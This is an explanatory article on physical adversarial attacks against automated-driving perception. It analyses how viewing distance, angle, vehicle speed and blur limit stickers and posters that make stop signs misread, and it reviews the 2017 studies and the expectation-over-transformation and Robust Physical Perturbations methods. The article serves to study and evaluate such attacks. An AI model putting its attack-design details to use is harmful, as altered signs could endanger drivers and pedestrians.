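# How viewing distance, viewing angle and vehicle speed limit physical attacks on vehicle perception

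## How the image of a road sign changes as a car approaches

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The attacker does not change the model or its training data. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) places such attacks at the stage when the trained model makes predictions, and gives a modified traffic sign as an example. A physical adversarial example is a real object altered so that a camera-based model misreads or misses it.

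In early work on adversarial examples, researchers altered digital images directly and could change any pixel by any amount. On the road, an attacker can change only the object, and the camera determines how that change appears in the image. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) chose road signs partly because an attacker with no access to a car's systems can still alter objects the car depends on. They identified the camera's distance and angle as the conditions that change fastest. In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether any adversarial pattern could remain effective despite these changes, and much of the dispute was about geometry.

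What counts as a wrong answer depends on the software. A classifier labels an image already cropped to one object. Eykholt and colleagues attacked classifiers, and in their main tests they controlled the cropping by hand. A detector has a harder task because it must find the objects in the whole camera frame as well as label them. A tracker links detections across frames and determines whether an object is there. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a common design in which the tracker opens a track once the detector has found an object in a set number of consecutive frames. It deletes the track only after a longer run of frames without a match, so a single missed frame does not remove the object. The paper's settings, taken from earlier work, are 6 frames to open a track and 60 to delete it, at 30 frames per second.

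Carmakers sell sign detection as a driver-assistance function called traffic sign recognition. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found evidence of it in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States.

A hiding attack makes the system miss an object that is present, while an appearing attack makes it report one that is absent. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) presents both and notes that a detector predicts whether an object exists as well as what it is, which gives the attacker more to overcome. A classifier always returns some label, so an attack on it aims to make that label wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as "Speed Limit 45" for a stop sign.

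### Distance and size

The pinhole model of a camera is enough to work out how large a sign appears in the image. Light from each edge of the sign travels in a straight line through a single point and lands on a flat sensor behind it. The sign and that point form a triangle, and the image and the same point form a smaller triangle of the same shape. The sign's width L therefore stands to its distance D as the image width s stands to the focal length f, which gives

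s = fL/D

Here D is the distance measured along the camera's axis, and s is in pixels if f is in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the image of a sign 0.75 m wide is 2,000 × 0.75 / 50 = 30 pixels wide at 50 m. Halving the distance doubles the width, to 60 pixels at 25 m, and at 10 m the image is 150 pixels wide.

The sign size and focal length are both realistic. The Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the US sign manual, sets 30 inches (0.76 m) as the minimum size for a stop sign on a single-lane road. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which presents recordings from the self-driving company Waymo, lists a front camera whose image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 25.2 degrees to each side. For that camera, the formula linking field of view to focal length in *CoIn3D* (2026), a paper on detectors that must work with different cameras,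 gives a focal length of about 2,040 pixels.

Whatever an attacker sticks on the sign shrinks at the same rate:

| Distance | Sign (0.75 m) | Sticker (0.2 m) | Detail within the pattern (2 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 30 pixels | 8 pixels | 0.8 pixels |
| 25 m | 60 pixels | 16 pixels | 1.6 pixels |
| 10 m | 150 pixels | 40 pixels | 4 pixels |

Fine detail disappears first because each pixel records one colour, roughly the average of the light from the patch of sign it covers. At 50 m that patch is 2.5 cm across, so a checkerboard of 2 cm squares blends into a nearly even tone, while a 20 cm sticker keeps its overall colour and a rough outline. For a parked car at 10 m, the patch is 0.5 cm across and the checkerboard is clearly visible. Eykholt and colleagues concluded that a physical pattern cannot be arbitrarily faint or small, because the camera has to be able to detect it.

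Some attacks weaken with distance, but others can work better from farther away, so a close-up test is not necessarily the hardest for the system to pass. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of patches along the edges of signs, success fell as the camera moved away. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), which tested an infrared display in front of signs, reports one case in which success was low at 5 m and higher at 10 to 20 m.

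A distance in metres also means little without the size of the object and the focal length of the camera. *The Outline of Deception* used prints on A4 paper and acknowledges that this made the signs much smaller than real ones. Some of the photographs were taken from 0.5 m away. By the pinhole formula, a sign as wide as an A4 sheet (0.21 m) then looks as large as a 0.75 m sign at about 1.8 m, where a driver would be almost level with the post. The error can also go the other way, since the oversized 48-inch stop sign in the US manual is still 49 pixels wide at 50 m. Halving the focal length halves every pixel count in the table.

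Focal length affects a detector's accuracy as well as the size of the sign in the image. *Towards Intrinsic-Aware Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that shifting the centre of the image by 200 pixels did little harm to a detector that estimates objects' positions from one camera, while an equal change in focal length did much more. Some attack studies now account for focal length. The experiments in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, used footage from a camera whose focal length and resolution matched those in Baidu Apollo, an industry-grade driving system.

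### Distance and angle

The viewing angle is the angle between the direction the sign faces and the line from the sign to the camera. On a straight road, if the sign squarely faces the traffic and stands y metres to the side of the camera's path, the tangent of this angle is y/D, where D is the distance to the sign along the road. For a sign 3 m to the side, the angle increases from about 3 degrees at 50 m to 7 degrees at 25 m, 17 degrees at 10 m and 37 degrees at 4 m.

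Installers who follow the manual produce roughly this layout. FHWA advises them to mount signs at right angles to the traffic they serve and at least 12 feet (3.7 m) from the edge of the traffic lane, but allows much smaller offsets in towns. A 3 m offset from the camera suits a town street. On a rural road, with the camera in the middle of a 3.6 m lane, the offset is nearer 5.5 m, and the angle is 6 degrees at 50 m and 29 degrees at 10 m. Waymo's front camera covers 25.2 degrees to each side, so the town sign would leave its frame at about 6 m and the rural one at about 12 m. Only a wider lens or a side camera would record the view at 37 degrees.

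On a straight road, a sign 50 m ahead would have to stand 29 m off to the side to be seen at 30 degrees. Wide angles at long range usually come from bends, turns at junctions, and signs that face another road. On a bend with a radius of 100 m, a sign set square to the road at its post is seen at about 14 degrees from a car 50 m back along the curve. The actual angle may well be smaller, because FHWA advises aiming signs on curves at approaching traffic rather than following the edge of the road. Eykholt and colleagues also attribute changes of angle to turning, changing lanes and following a curve. Their stationary camera positions roughly match a straight approach, since they tested 60 degrees only from 5 feet away and tested only head-on views from 25 feet outwards.

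When a camera points directly at a sign that faces partly away from it, the sign looks narrower, an effect called foreshortening. The sign's width in the image shrinks in proportion to the cosine of the viewing angle, while its height stays the same. The width falls by only 3% at 15 degrees and 13% at 30 degrees, but by half at 60 degrees. At that angle, a square 0.2 m sticker 10 m away would cover 20 by 40 pixels instead of 40 by 40.

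A camera in a car usually points down the road rather than at the sign, so the sign's shape in the image depends on more than the viewing angle. A flat sensor stretches objects near the edge of the picture. The sign's ratio of width to height in the image changes by a factor of cos θ / cos α, where θ is the viewing angle and α is the angle between the camera's axis and the direction to the sign. On a straight road, with the sign square to the traffic, the two angles are equal and the factor is 1, so in a pinhole camera the sign keeps its proportions until it leaves the frame. Real lenses depart from this model, most of all near the edges. The image is squashed when the angles differ, for example when the sign faces a side road or has twisted on its post.

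Turning a sign in front of a camera is a poor substitute for driving past it. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) criticised earlier studies for moving the camera straight at a stop sign and rotating the sign to imitate other angles, since no car drives straight at a roadside sign. They placed their own stop sign beside the road and filmed along the driving direction from 45 m to 4 m.

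### What speed changes

On a given road, a car passes through the same distances and angles at any speed, but its speed determines how many frames the camera records at each of them and how much time the car has to act on what it detects. A camera that records η frames per second from a car moving at v metres per second records η/v frames per metre. At 30 frames per second and 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), that is 2.2 frames per metre, or one every 46 cm. The approach from 50 m to 10 m from the sign takes 2.9 seconds and yields 86 frames. Driving at 100 km/h halves both. Only the part of the approach where the car can still brake in time affects whether it stops.

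With the settings from Jia and colleagues, a tracker keeps a sign's track for 2 seconds after the last detection. In that time a car covers 28 m at 50 km/h and 56 m at 100 km/h. If a hiding attack begins to work only after the tracker has picked up the sign, the car may therefore reach the sign before the attack has any effect.

Most frames show a small sign. In the example, 54 of the 86 frames come from between 50 m and 25 m, where the sign is at most 60 pixels wide, and only 32 come from between 25 m and 10 m. Wang and colleagues (2023) derived the general rule that, at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign is close to size s is proportional to 1/s². Doubling the speed halves the number of frames at every size, so the proportions stay the same.

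Speed also blurs the image. The centre of a sign at lateral offset y lies fy/D pixels from the middle of the frame, and as the car closes in at speed v, that point slides outwards at

f·y·v/D² pixels per second

Multiplying the sign's speed across the image by the exposure time gives the length of the blur. At 50 km/h, the car moves 14 cm during a 10-millisecond exposure. With the same focal length of 2,000 pixels and an offset of 3 m, the blur is about 2 pixels at 20 m and about 8 pixels at 10 m, so halving the distance quadruples it. *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025), a paper on cars that share their camera views, gives a formula for motion in any direction. It reduces to nearly the same expression for a camera facing the direction of travel, and gives a blur of 28 pixels at 10 m for a camera facing sideways.

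Motion blur can outweigh the detail gained as the car gets closer. A smear of 8 pixels at 10 m covers about 4 cm on the sign, more than the 2.5 cm that one pixel covers at 50 m. In this example, the blur reaches one pixel at about 29 m. Pixel size limits detail beyond that distance, and blur limits it at shorter distances, at least horizontally. At 10 m, a parked car would record the 2 cm checkerboard clearly, but a car passing at 50 km/h would largely lose it. A 0.2 m sticker would only get soft edges.

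The amount of motion blur depends on the light. *A Dataset and Model for Realistic License Plate Deblurring* (2024) explains that cameras lengthen their exposure in dim surroundings to gather enough light, so fast objects leave a trail within a single frame. With an exposure of 1 millisecond, the blur at 10 m would be less than a pixel. A slow drive in bright sunshine therefore avoids blur that a faster car would encounter at dusk. Waymo's cameras also add a smaller distortion. Their rolling shutters expose the rows of the image one after another, so a sign moving across the frame appears slightly skewed.

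### Counting success

The attack success rate is the share of frames, positions or approaches in which the attack works. Here, an approach is one complete drive towards the object, from the first possible sighting until the car passes or stops. In their stationary tests, Eykholt and colleagues counted 15 positions, each a combination of distance and angle, so each one changes the result by almost 7 percentage points. In their moving tests, they counted every tenth frame. For production cars, Wang and colleagues counted traffic sign reaction tasks, each of which is in practice one approach. The attack succeeds if the car fails to display the sign when the driver needs it.

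These units can give very different figures for the same attack. Suppose a pattern hides a sign completely beyond 25 m and has no effect any closer. Over the drive from 50 m to 10 m, it works in 54 of 86 frames, or 63%. If the count starts at 100 m, the same attack has a rate of 83%. In photographs taken from 5, 10, 15 and 20 m, the distances in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, the rate is zero. If each approach counts as one trial, the attack succeeds only if 25 m is too little room for the car to respond. Reporting the rate for each distance band, such as 15 to 20 m, at least shows where the attack works.

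The count from 100 m has another fault. The sign is only 15 pixels wide at that distance, and a detector might miss it even without a pattern on it. Such misses don't measure the attack's effect. The remedy is a clean baseline, which is the same system's performance on the unaltered object under the same viewing conditions. Eykholt and colleagues built this into their success rate. Among the views in which the classifier reads the clean sign correctly, it is the share in which the altered sign produces the attacker's chosen label. *The Outline of Deception* used a similar check, confirming that all four of its models read the clean signs correctly in every camera set-up before counting errors on the altered ones.

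For a vehicle test to be useful, testers have to decide before anyone drives which distances, angles and speeds to include. They also have to decide what rate of attack success counts as a failure of the system, and what unit to use when counting successes.

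## The 2017 claim that changing distance defeats the attack

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) showed that an adversarial image can survive printing. The researchers printed altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages roughly straight on with a phone, and gave the cropped photographs to an image classifier, which still mislabelled many of them. A camera in a moving car has no such fixed view. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and two colleagues at the University of Illinois used this difference to argue, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, that a pattern on a stop sign misleads a detector only within a small range of distances. They argued that the car would detect the sign correctly during the rest of its approach, so a majority vote over recent frames would still find it.

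### Attacks and prints

Lu and colleagues took 180 photographs of stop signs with an iPhone from the passenger side of a car, at various distances and angles and in different light. They altered the signs with three existing methods for attacking digital images:

- The fast sign method works out, for every pixel, whether a higher or a lower value would increase the model's error. It then shifts every pixel by the same amount, ε, in that direction.
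- The iterative method repeats this in small steps, here 20 of them, and keeps the total change to any pixel within a set limit.
- The L-BFGS method, named after the optimisation algorithm it uses, searches for a small change that moves the model towards a chosen wrong answer.

They set ε to 51 on a scale of 0 to 255, while Kurakin and colleagues had used at most 16 in their photographs. They chose patterns this strong, which are easy to see, because if these failed, fainter ones should fail too. They also tried smaller values and found the attacks even less effective, but gave no figures.

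The patterns targeted two models. For YOLO, a widely used detector, the researchers altered the first 100 photographs. The other model was a traffic sign classifier with a standard network design called VGG16. After training it on German signs, they found it could not recognise American stop signs, so they added 150 of their own photographs to its training data, which left 30 for the attack. They printed each of the 130 signs on A4 paper in four versions, one clean and three altered, and photographed every print with a webcam from 0.5 m and 1.5 m.

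These distances are short even after allowing for the small prints. By the pinhole formula, they correspond to 1.8 m and 5.4 m from a 0.75 m sign, and a car at 50 km/h travels from one to the other in about a quarter of a second. Tests at close range are still common. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the researchers stuck two printed bars on a real speed limit sign and photographed it from four distances, up to 4.58 m. Four ordinary classifiers identified the sign correctly in 6 of the 16 cases.

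### What the prints showed

To score the prints, Lu and colleagues used the destruction rate, a measure that Kurakin and colleagues had introduced. It is the share of working adversarial images that stop working after some change, such as printing and photographing:

d = R/F

F is the number of images that the model labels correctly when clean and wrongly when altered. R is the number of those images whose altered version the model labels correctly after the change. The rate d is R/F, so no attack survives when d is 100%, and the attack success rate among these images is 1 − d. Each print counts as one image.

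| Model attacked | Method | YOLO detects at 0.5 m (altered / clean) | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | YOLO detects at 1.5 m (altered / clean) | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | Fast sign | 57% / 65% | 78% | 29% / 28% | 82% |
| YOLO | Iterative | 29% / 65% | 32% | 27% / 28% | 86% |
| YOLO | L-BFGS | 34% / 65% | 51% | 33% / 28% | 93% |
| Classifier | Fast sign | 47% / 67% | 70% | 7% / 30% | 22% |
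| Classifier | Iterative | 40% / 67% | 60% | 20% / 30% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% / 67% | 90% | 34% / 30% | 100% |

The strongest evidence for the claim is the iterative attack on YOLO. Its destruction rate rises from 32% at 0.5 m to 86% at 1.5 m, so the attack success rate falls from 68% to 14%. The destruction rate rises with distance in five of the six rows, but by only 4 and 7 percentage points in two of them.

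These percentages are calculated from fewer signs than the 100 and 30 tested. According to the formula, F should be the number of signs that YOLO detected in the clean digital images. But YOLO detected only 11 of the 100 cropped signs, and no whole number out of 11 gives 32%. The figures do fit if F is the number of clean prints that YOLO detected from the same distance. It detected 65 at 0.5 m and 28 at 1.5 m, and 21 of 65 is 32%, while 24 of 28 is 86%. All twelve rates in the table fit this reading. If it is right, each distance has its own clean baseline, as it should, but the rates at 1.5 m are calculated from 28 signs for the detector attacks and 9 for the classifier attacks.

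The low baseline also makes the main result harder to interpret. YOLO detected 29 of the 100 iterative prints at 0.5 m and 27 at 1.5 m, while its detections of clean prints fell from 65 to 28. The paper's explanation is that the camera no longer resolved the pattern from farther away, so an altered sign became as easy to find as a clean one. But the 28 clean signs that YOLO still found at 1.5 m were presumably the clearest of the set, and they may have been the hardest to hide at any distance. Tracking those 28 signs at both distances would have separated the two explanations. Small differences in the table mean little, since at 1.5 m YOLO found 33 signs with the L-BFGS pattern, which was supposed to hide them, and 28 without it.

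YOLO did badly even on clean signs, partly because it was tested on prints of poor photographs. It found only 30% of the signs in the original full photographs, because many were far away. Lu and colleagues also note that YOLO has trouble with small objects. In one of their examples, it detected every sign at 0.5 m, altered or not, and none at 1.5 m.

One attack, the fast sign pattern made against the classifier, instead worked better from farther away, and its destruction rate fell from 70% to 22%. At 0.5 m, YOLO found 14 of 30 altered signs and 20 clean ones. At 1.5 m, it found 2 altered signs and 9 clean ones. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the texture of the patterns. Those made against the classifier were generally coarser, and coarse patterns remain visible from farther away, which agrees with the pixel arithmetic for stickers and checkerboards. They concluded that each pattern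 works best at a particular distance and weakens on either side. That may well be true, but showing a peak requires measurements from at least three distances, and they used two.

This attack was also the most effective of the six at 1.5 m, even though it was made to fool a different model. Lu and colleagues tested all the prints on YOLO, including those made to fool the classifier. They had added the classifier in case their attack on the detector had some unexpected fault. Because they never ran the classifier on the photographs, its half of the table measures both how well the patterns transfer between models and how they respond to distance.

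### The drive and the angle test

For the road test, Lu and colleagues printed three stop signs and their altered versions on large posters, cut them out and attached them one at a time to a real stop sign. They mounted the webcam on the windshield of a Lincoln MKZ, connected it to a computer running YOLO, and drove towards the sign several times while recording 2 frames per second.

YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one drive it classified a sign as a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the others, and the paper attributed the mistakes to low resolution and ordinary detector error. The camera had to be closer for YOLO to detect the printed signs, including the unaltered ones, than to detect a real stop sign, because the printed signs were smaller, blurrier and less reflective.

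The paper attributes the failed attacks to the camera never coming close enough to resolve the pattern before the sign left the frame. That is a good reason to think these particular patterns were harmless on that road. But the car apparently never entered a range where the attack works, so the drive could not show a car passing into and out of one. The drive was also sampled at only 2 frames per second. At 50 km/h, that is one frame every 7 m, or about 6 frames between 50 m and 10 m from the sign, compared with 86 at 30 frames per second. The paper gives neither the speed of the drives nor the share of frames in which YOLO found each sign.

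There is even less evidence on angle. Lu and colleagues printed one clean sign and one altered with the fast sign method on a poster, then filmed them in the laboratory. YOLO detected both from 20 cm to 2 m, except that at one angle from about 20 cm it classified the altered sign as a toilet. Lu and colleagues call this a simple experiment and say that the effect of angle needs a proper study.

### The majority vote

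The reassurance in the paper's title depends on the rolling vote, which Lu and colleagues proposed but did not test. The software would look at the most recent frames and report a sign if the detector found one in more than half of them. Lu and colleagues expected the vote to be correct at first, because attacks are weaker at a distance and the detector would therefore be right in the first frames after the sign came into range.

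Whether that works depends on how much time the vote covers, which they did not specify. If it covers one second, then at 30 frames per second and 50 km/h it includes 30 frames and 14 m of road. A pattern that hides the sign over a 5 m stretch spoils about 11 of those frames, so the vote is still correct. Once the stretch is longer than 7 m, the vote can be wrong for part of the approach. At 100 km/h the same second covers 28 m, so the vote tolerates a stretch of up to 14 m, but the car also travels twice as far before the software reaches a result. In the actual drive, one second contained two frames, so the two sports-ball frames would have filled the window if they had been consecutive.

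The expectation that a vehicle will read the sign correctly in the first, most distant frames fails for coarse patterns like the fast sign attack on the classifier, which worked best from farther away. A majority vote across frames also works only if the detector finds clean signs more than half the time. If the detection rates for clean prints at 1.5 m, 28% and 30%, applied to every frame of a drive, the vote would usually reject an unaltered stop sign.

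Another difficulty is that voting removes random errors well but not consistent ones. Elsewhere, the paper describes taking several pictures in the same setting to tell attacks from ordinary mistakes, because detector errors are "quite random while adversarial effects are quite consistent". A consistent error survives the vote unless the car soon leaves the range in which the error occurs, so the vote adds little protection of its own and depends on that range being narrow.

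A method similar to voting had already worked on still images. In *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) attacked a classifier of handwritten digits with a fast sign method until it misread all 10,000 test images. Trimming each image by one pixel and stretching it back to size restored the correct answer in 78% of cases. Adding up the classifier's predictions for five slightly different crops restored it in 91%. But the attack on each image was designed only for the uncropped view, and the patterns in the Illinois study were also each designed for a single view.

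### Patterns made for one view

Lu and colleagues computed each pattern from one photograph, at one size and from one angle, without optimizing it to work at other sizes. Their experiment therefore tested whether the patterns would be robust to distance without being designed for it, and mostly they were not.

Other work from the same year confirms that finding, but also shows that an attack can work at several image sizes if it is computed for all of them. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) studies models that label every pixel of an image, and in one experiment it tests a network at 50%, 75% and 100% of full resolution. An iterative attack computed at 50% left the network with 18% of its normal accuracy at that resolution, but with 99.5% and 100% at the other two. When the researchers computed the attack over all three resolutions together,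 the network kept only 17 to 20% at each. These were digital attacks on three fixed sizes, which is much easier than attacking a road sign as a vehicle approaches it.

The first reply to the Illinois paper made the same point within days. *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), posted by the AI company OpenAI on 17 July 2017, reported that enlarging an ordinary adversarial picture of a cat by 0.2% was enough to stop it fooling the classifier. A sign 50 m from a car appears larger by that much when the car moves 10 cm closer. Athalye also presented a picture that fooled the classifier at every size he had chosen. He made it with an early form of expectation over transformation, which optimises a pattern for its average effect over many simulated viewing conditions.

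Kurakin and colleagues had already called their own results a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve by modelling the camera while designing the pattern. In Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University said that a more sophisticated attacker would probably design for different angles. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, read the Illinois results as evidence that the altered signs did interfere with the detector. They did at 0.5 m, where the iterative pattern cut detections from 65 to 29.

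Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their attack on YOLO was also weaker than it needed to be. To hide a stop sign, an attack only has to lower the detector's confidence that a stop sign is present. Theirs pushed all of YOLO's outputs towards zero at once, including box coordinates and scores for other kinds of object, so much of the optimisation went into changing outputs that were irrelevant to hiding the sign. They planned to target the stop sign score alone in later work.

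The study is fair evidence that three standard attacks, each computed for a single view, rarely worked against one detector on the road. It could not show that changing distance defeats attacks in general, because it tested no attack designed to withstand the change. Its authors soon described it more modestly. David Forsyth, one of the four, told Quartz that the correct conclusion was "more research is needed". By October, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) described the July study as an account of its authors' own difficulties in making such signs, and its explanation as speculation.

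In the July paper, Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could construct examples "that are adversarial for many or most viewing conditions". They expected that constructing them would reveal a good deal about how deep networks represent patterns, and thought that if it couldn't be done, adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity with little practical effect.

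## Patterns optimised over many viewpoints: the printed turtle and the stickered stop sign

Two groups published answers to that question before the end of July 2017. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) gave a full account of expectation over transformation, the method Athalye had sketched on OpenAI's website. Days later, Eykholt and colleagues posted the first version of their road sign study, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017). Both groups designed each pattern for a range of views instead of a single photograph. Athalye and Sutskever simulated the views on a computer, while Eykholt and colleagues started from photographs of real signs.

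### From one view to an average over many

An ordinary targeted attack on a classifier solves this problem:

maximise log P(y* | x′), with no pixel of x′ more than ε away from x

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, y* is the label the attacker wants, and P(y* | x′) is the probability the classifier assigns to that label. Athalye and Sutskever solved the optimisation problem with projected gradient descent, which closely resembles the iterative method in the Illinois study.

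This calculation ignores how the classifier responds to any other view. Athalye and Sutskever's remedy was to put the changes of view into the objective:

maximise the average, over t drawn from T, of log P(y* | t(x′)), with the same limit on each pixel

Each t is one transformation, such as enlarging the image 1.7 times and turning it by 10 degrees. T is the distribution from which the attacker draws them. There are infinitely many possible views, so the program estimates the average from samples:

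1. It draws a few transformations at random from T.
2. It applies each of them to the current version of the altered image.
3. For each result, it works out how a change to every pixel of the altered image would affect the log probability of the target label.
4. It averages these directions, moves the altered image a small step that way, and trims back any pixel that has moved more than ε.
5. It draws new transformations and repeats.

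The logarithm heavily penalises complete failures. Suppose a pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.99 in nine views and 0.001 in the tenth, for an average log probability of −0.70. A pattern that reaches only 0.6 in all ten views scores higher, at −0.51, so the optimisation favours patterns that work moderately well in every view. Failure in a rare view still has little effect, though. If the failed view made up 1% of the samples instead of 10%, it would lower the average by only 0.07.

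Athalye and Sutskever tested the method on a photograph of a tabby cat, trying to make Inception v3, a Google image classifier, label it "oil filter" at every zoom level from 1 to 5 times. They set ε to 0.05, or about 13 on the scale of 0 to 255, a quarter of what Lu and colleagues had allowed. The ordinary attack worked only at a zoom of 1. They then optimised one image for zooms of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times, and it worked at those levels but not in between. Only expectation over transformation, with zoom levels drawn at random from the whole range, produced an image that worked throughout.

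Because the attack fails between the five zoom levels, testers who check only the distances it was optimised for can record complete success for an attack that fails during most of the approach. If they test only distances between those levels, they can miss that the attack works at the optimised ones.

### What the chosen range covers

The attacker chooses T, the distribution of views for which the pattern is optimised. The 2018 version of the paper, which Athalye wrote with different co-authors, states that the method gives no guarantees for views outside T. It also lists the ranges used in each experiment. For comparison with an approach to a road sign, the third column of the table converts each range into a drive that starts 50 m from the sign and changes the sign's apparent size by the same factor.

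| Test | Range of size or distance | Equivalent drive from 50 m | Rotation | Classified as the attacker's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digital image (2017) | Zoom of 1 to 5 times | To 10 m | None | Throughout the range |
| 1,000 digital images | Scale of 0.9 to 1.4 | To 32 m | Up to 22.5 degrees either way | 96.4% of transformed images |
| 200 simulated 3D objects | Camera distance of 2.5 to 3.0 | To 42 m | Any | 83.4% of rendered views |
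| 3D-printed turtle | Designed for 2.5 to 3.0 | To 42 m | Any | 82 of 100 photographs |
| 3D-printed baseball | Designed for 2.5 to 3.0 | To 42 m | Any | 59 of 100 photographs |

For the two-dimensional test, Athalye and colleagues made 1,000 adversarial images and applied 1,000 random transformations to each. The transformations included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, shifts within the frame, slight changes in brightness and added noise. The rotations turn the picture in its own plane, like a crooked painting on a wall, so they don't test a change in viewing angle, which would foreshorten the image.

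Simulated objects needed another step, because the attacker controls the colours on the object's surface but the classifier receives a picture of the object from a particular viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues therefore included rendering, the calculation of how a surface looks from a given camera position, in the transformation. They allowed any rotation, which covers all viewing angles, but varied the camera distance only from 2.5 to 3.0 in the simulation's units. They then rendered each of the 200 objects in 100 views, and on average the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of the views.

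The researchers designed the printed turtle to be classified as a rifle. They added stronger changes of brightness and colour to the distribution because they found that even good 3D printers reproduce colours inaccurately. Out of 100 photographs of the turtle, the classifier labelled 82 as "rifle", 16 as something else and 2 as a turtle. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso did less well, with 59 photographs labelled "espresso", 31 labelled as something else and 10 labelled correctly. Counting only targeted successes understates how often the classifier was wrong, because it leaves out the other incorrect labels, which were often close to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

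These photographs are strong evidence against any general claim that changing the angle defeats an attack, but much weaker evidence about distance. The researchers walked around the objects and moved them up and down while taking pictures, without using a defined set of positions, so nobody can break the 82% down by distance or angle. labsix, the MIT student research group behind the turtle, claimed more than the data showed in its announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), which promised objects that fool networks "no matter how the objects are looked at".

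The digital cat covered a fivefold range of sizes, equivalent to a drive from 50 m to 10 m, but enlarging a digital picture does not remove detail from the pattern, whereas a camera 50 m from a sign loses the fine detail. Athalye and colleagues also found that more varied views generally require a larger change to the object, and that three-dimensional objects needed larger changes than flat images. If the limit on the change is too small or the distribution of views too broad, the method finds no pattern that works. A pattern that must work throughout a car's approach is therefore likely to be more visible than one that only has to fool a parked car.

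### Robust Physical Perturbations

Eykholt and colleagues named their algorithm Robust Physical Perturbations. For a targeted attack, it searches for the pattern δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + (1/k) Σ J(f(xᵢ + M·δ), y*)

The parts of this objective are:

- **The mask, M.** This is a grid of ones and zeros that confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign. The Illinois attacks also altered the background around the sign.
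- **The size of the pattern, ‖M·δ‖.** The weight λ determines how strongly the algorithm favours a faint or small pattern.
- **The non-printability score, NPS.** For each colour in the pattern, the algorithm multiplies together its distances from all the colours in a printable set. The product is zero if the colour matches any of them, so only colours that a printer cannot reproduce add to the total.
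- **The average loss over k photographs.** The loss J measures how far the classifier's answer f is from the target label y* when the pattern is added to photograph xᵢ.

The last part serves the same purpose as the average in expectation over transformation, but uses photographs of a real sign instead of simulated views. For the poster attack, the researchers took 34 photographs from different distances and angles and in different light. The final version of the algorithm also adds synthetic changes, such as different crops and brightness levels, and warps the pattern to match the sign's position in each picture.

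Real photographs include effects of the lens, the light and the sign's surface that are easy to get wrong in simulation. Athalye and colleagues objected that collecting and preparing photographs for each attack takes a lot of work, and that it is unclear how to extend the approach to solid objects. The second objection matters little for road signs, which are flat.

Eykholt and colleagues tested three patterns on stop signs, all with "Speed Limit 45" as the target. The poster was a full-size print of the sign with faint changes across its whole surface. The graffiti stickers spelled "LOVE" and "HATE". The art stickers were black and white rectangles, placed where a preliminary calculation had found the classifier most sensitive. When the software shrank the camera images, white areas blended with neighbouring colours, so the researchers manually made the stickers larger than the algorithm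 had specified. The high success rates therefore reflect both the optimisation and some trial and error with a camera.

The main target was LISA-CNN, a small classifier that the team trained on 17 types of American sign. It labelled 91% of its test images correctly. The team later made a separate set of art stickers for GTSRB-CNN, a larger classifier trained on German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones. Its test accuracy was 95.7%.

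### Fifteen stationary positions

Eykholt and colleagues found no standard method for evaluating physical attacks, so they proposed a two-stage test. The first stage uses a stationary camera at set positions, and the second uses a camera in a moving car. They expected an attack that often succeeded in both stages to work in most real driving.

In the stationary stage, they photographed the clean sign and the altered sign from seven distances between 5 and 40 feet. The table gives the number of positions at which the classifier produced the attacker's label.

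| Distance | Angles | Poster | Graffiti stickers | Art stickers | Art stickers, GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ft (1.5 m) | 0, 15, 30, 45, 60° | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 10 ft (3.0 m) | 0, 15, 30° | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 15 ft (4.6 m) | 0, 15° | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 20 ft (6.1 m) | 0, 15° | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 25, 30 and 40 ft (7.6 to 12.2 m) | 0° | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
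| All positions | | 100% | 66.67% | 100% | 80% |

The graffiti stickers worked more often at longer distances. They worked at only 1 of the 5 positions at 5 feet, but at all 7 positions at 15 feet or more. Without the 5-foot positions, which make up a third of the grid, the overall rate would be 90%.

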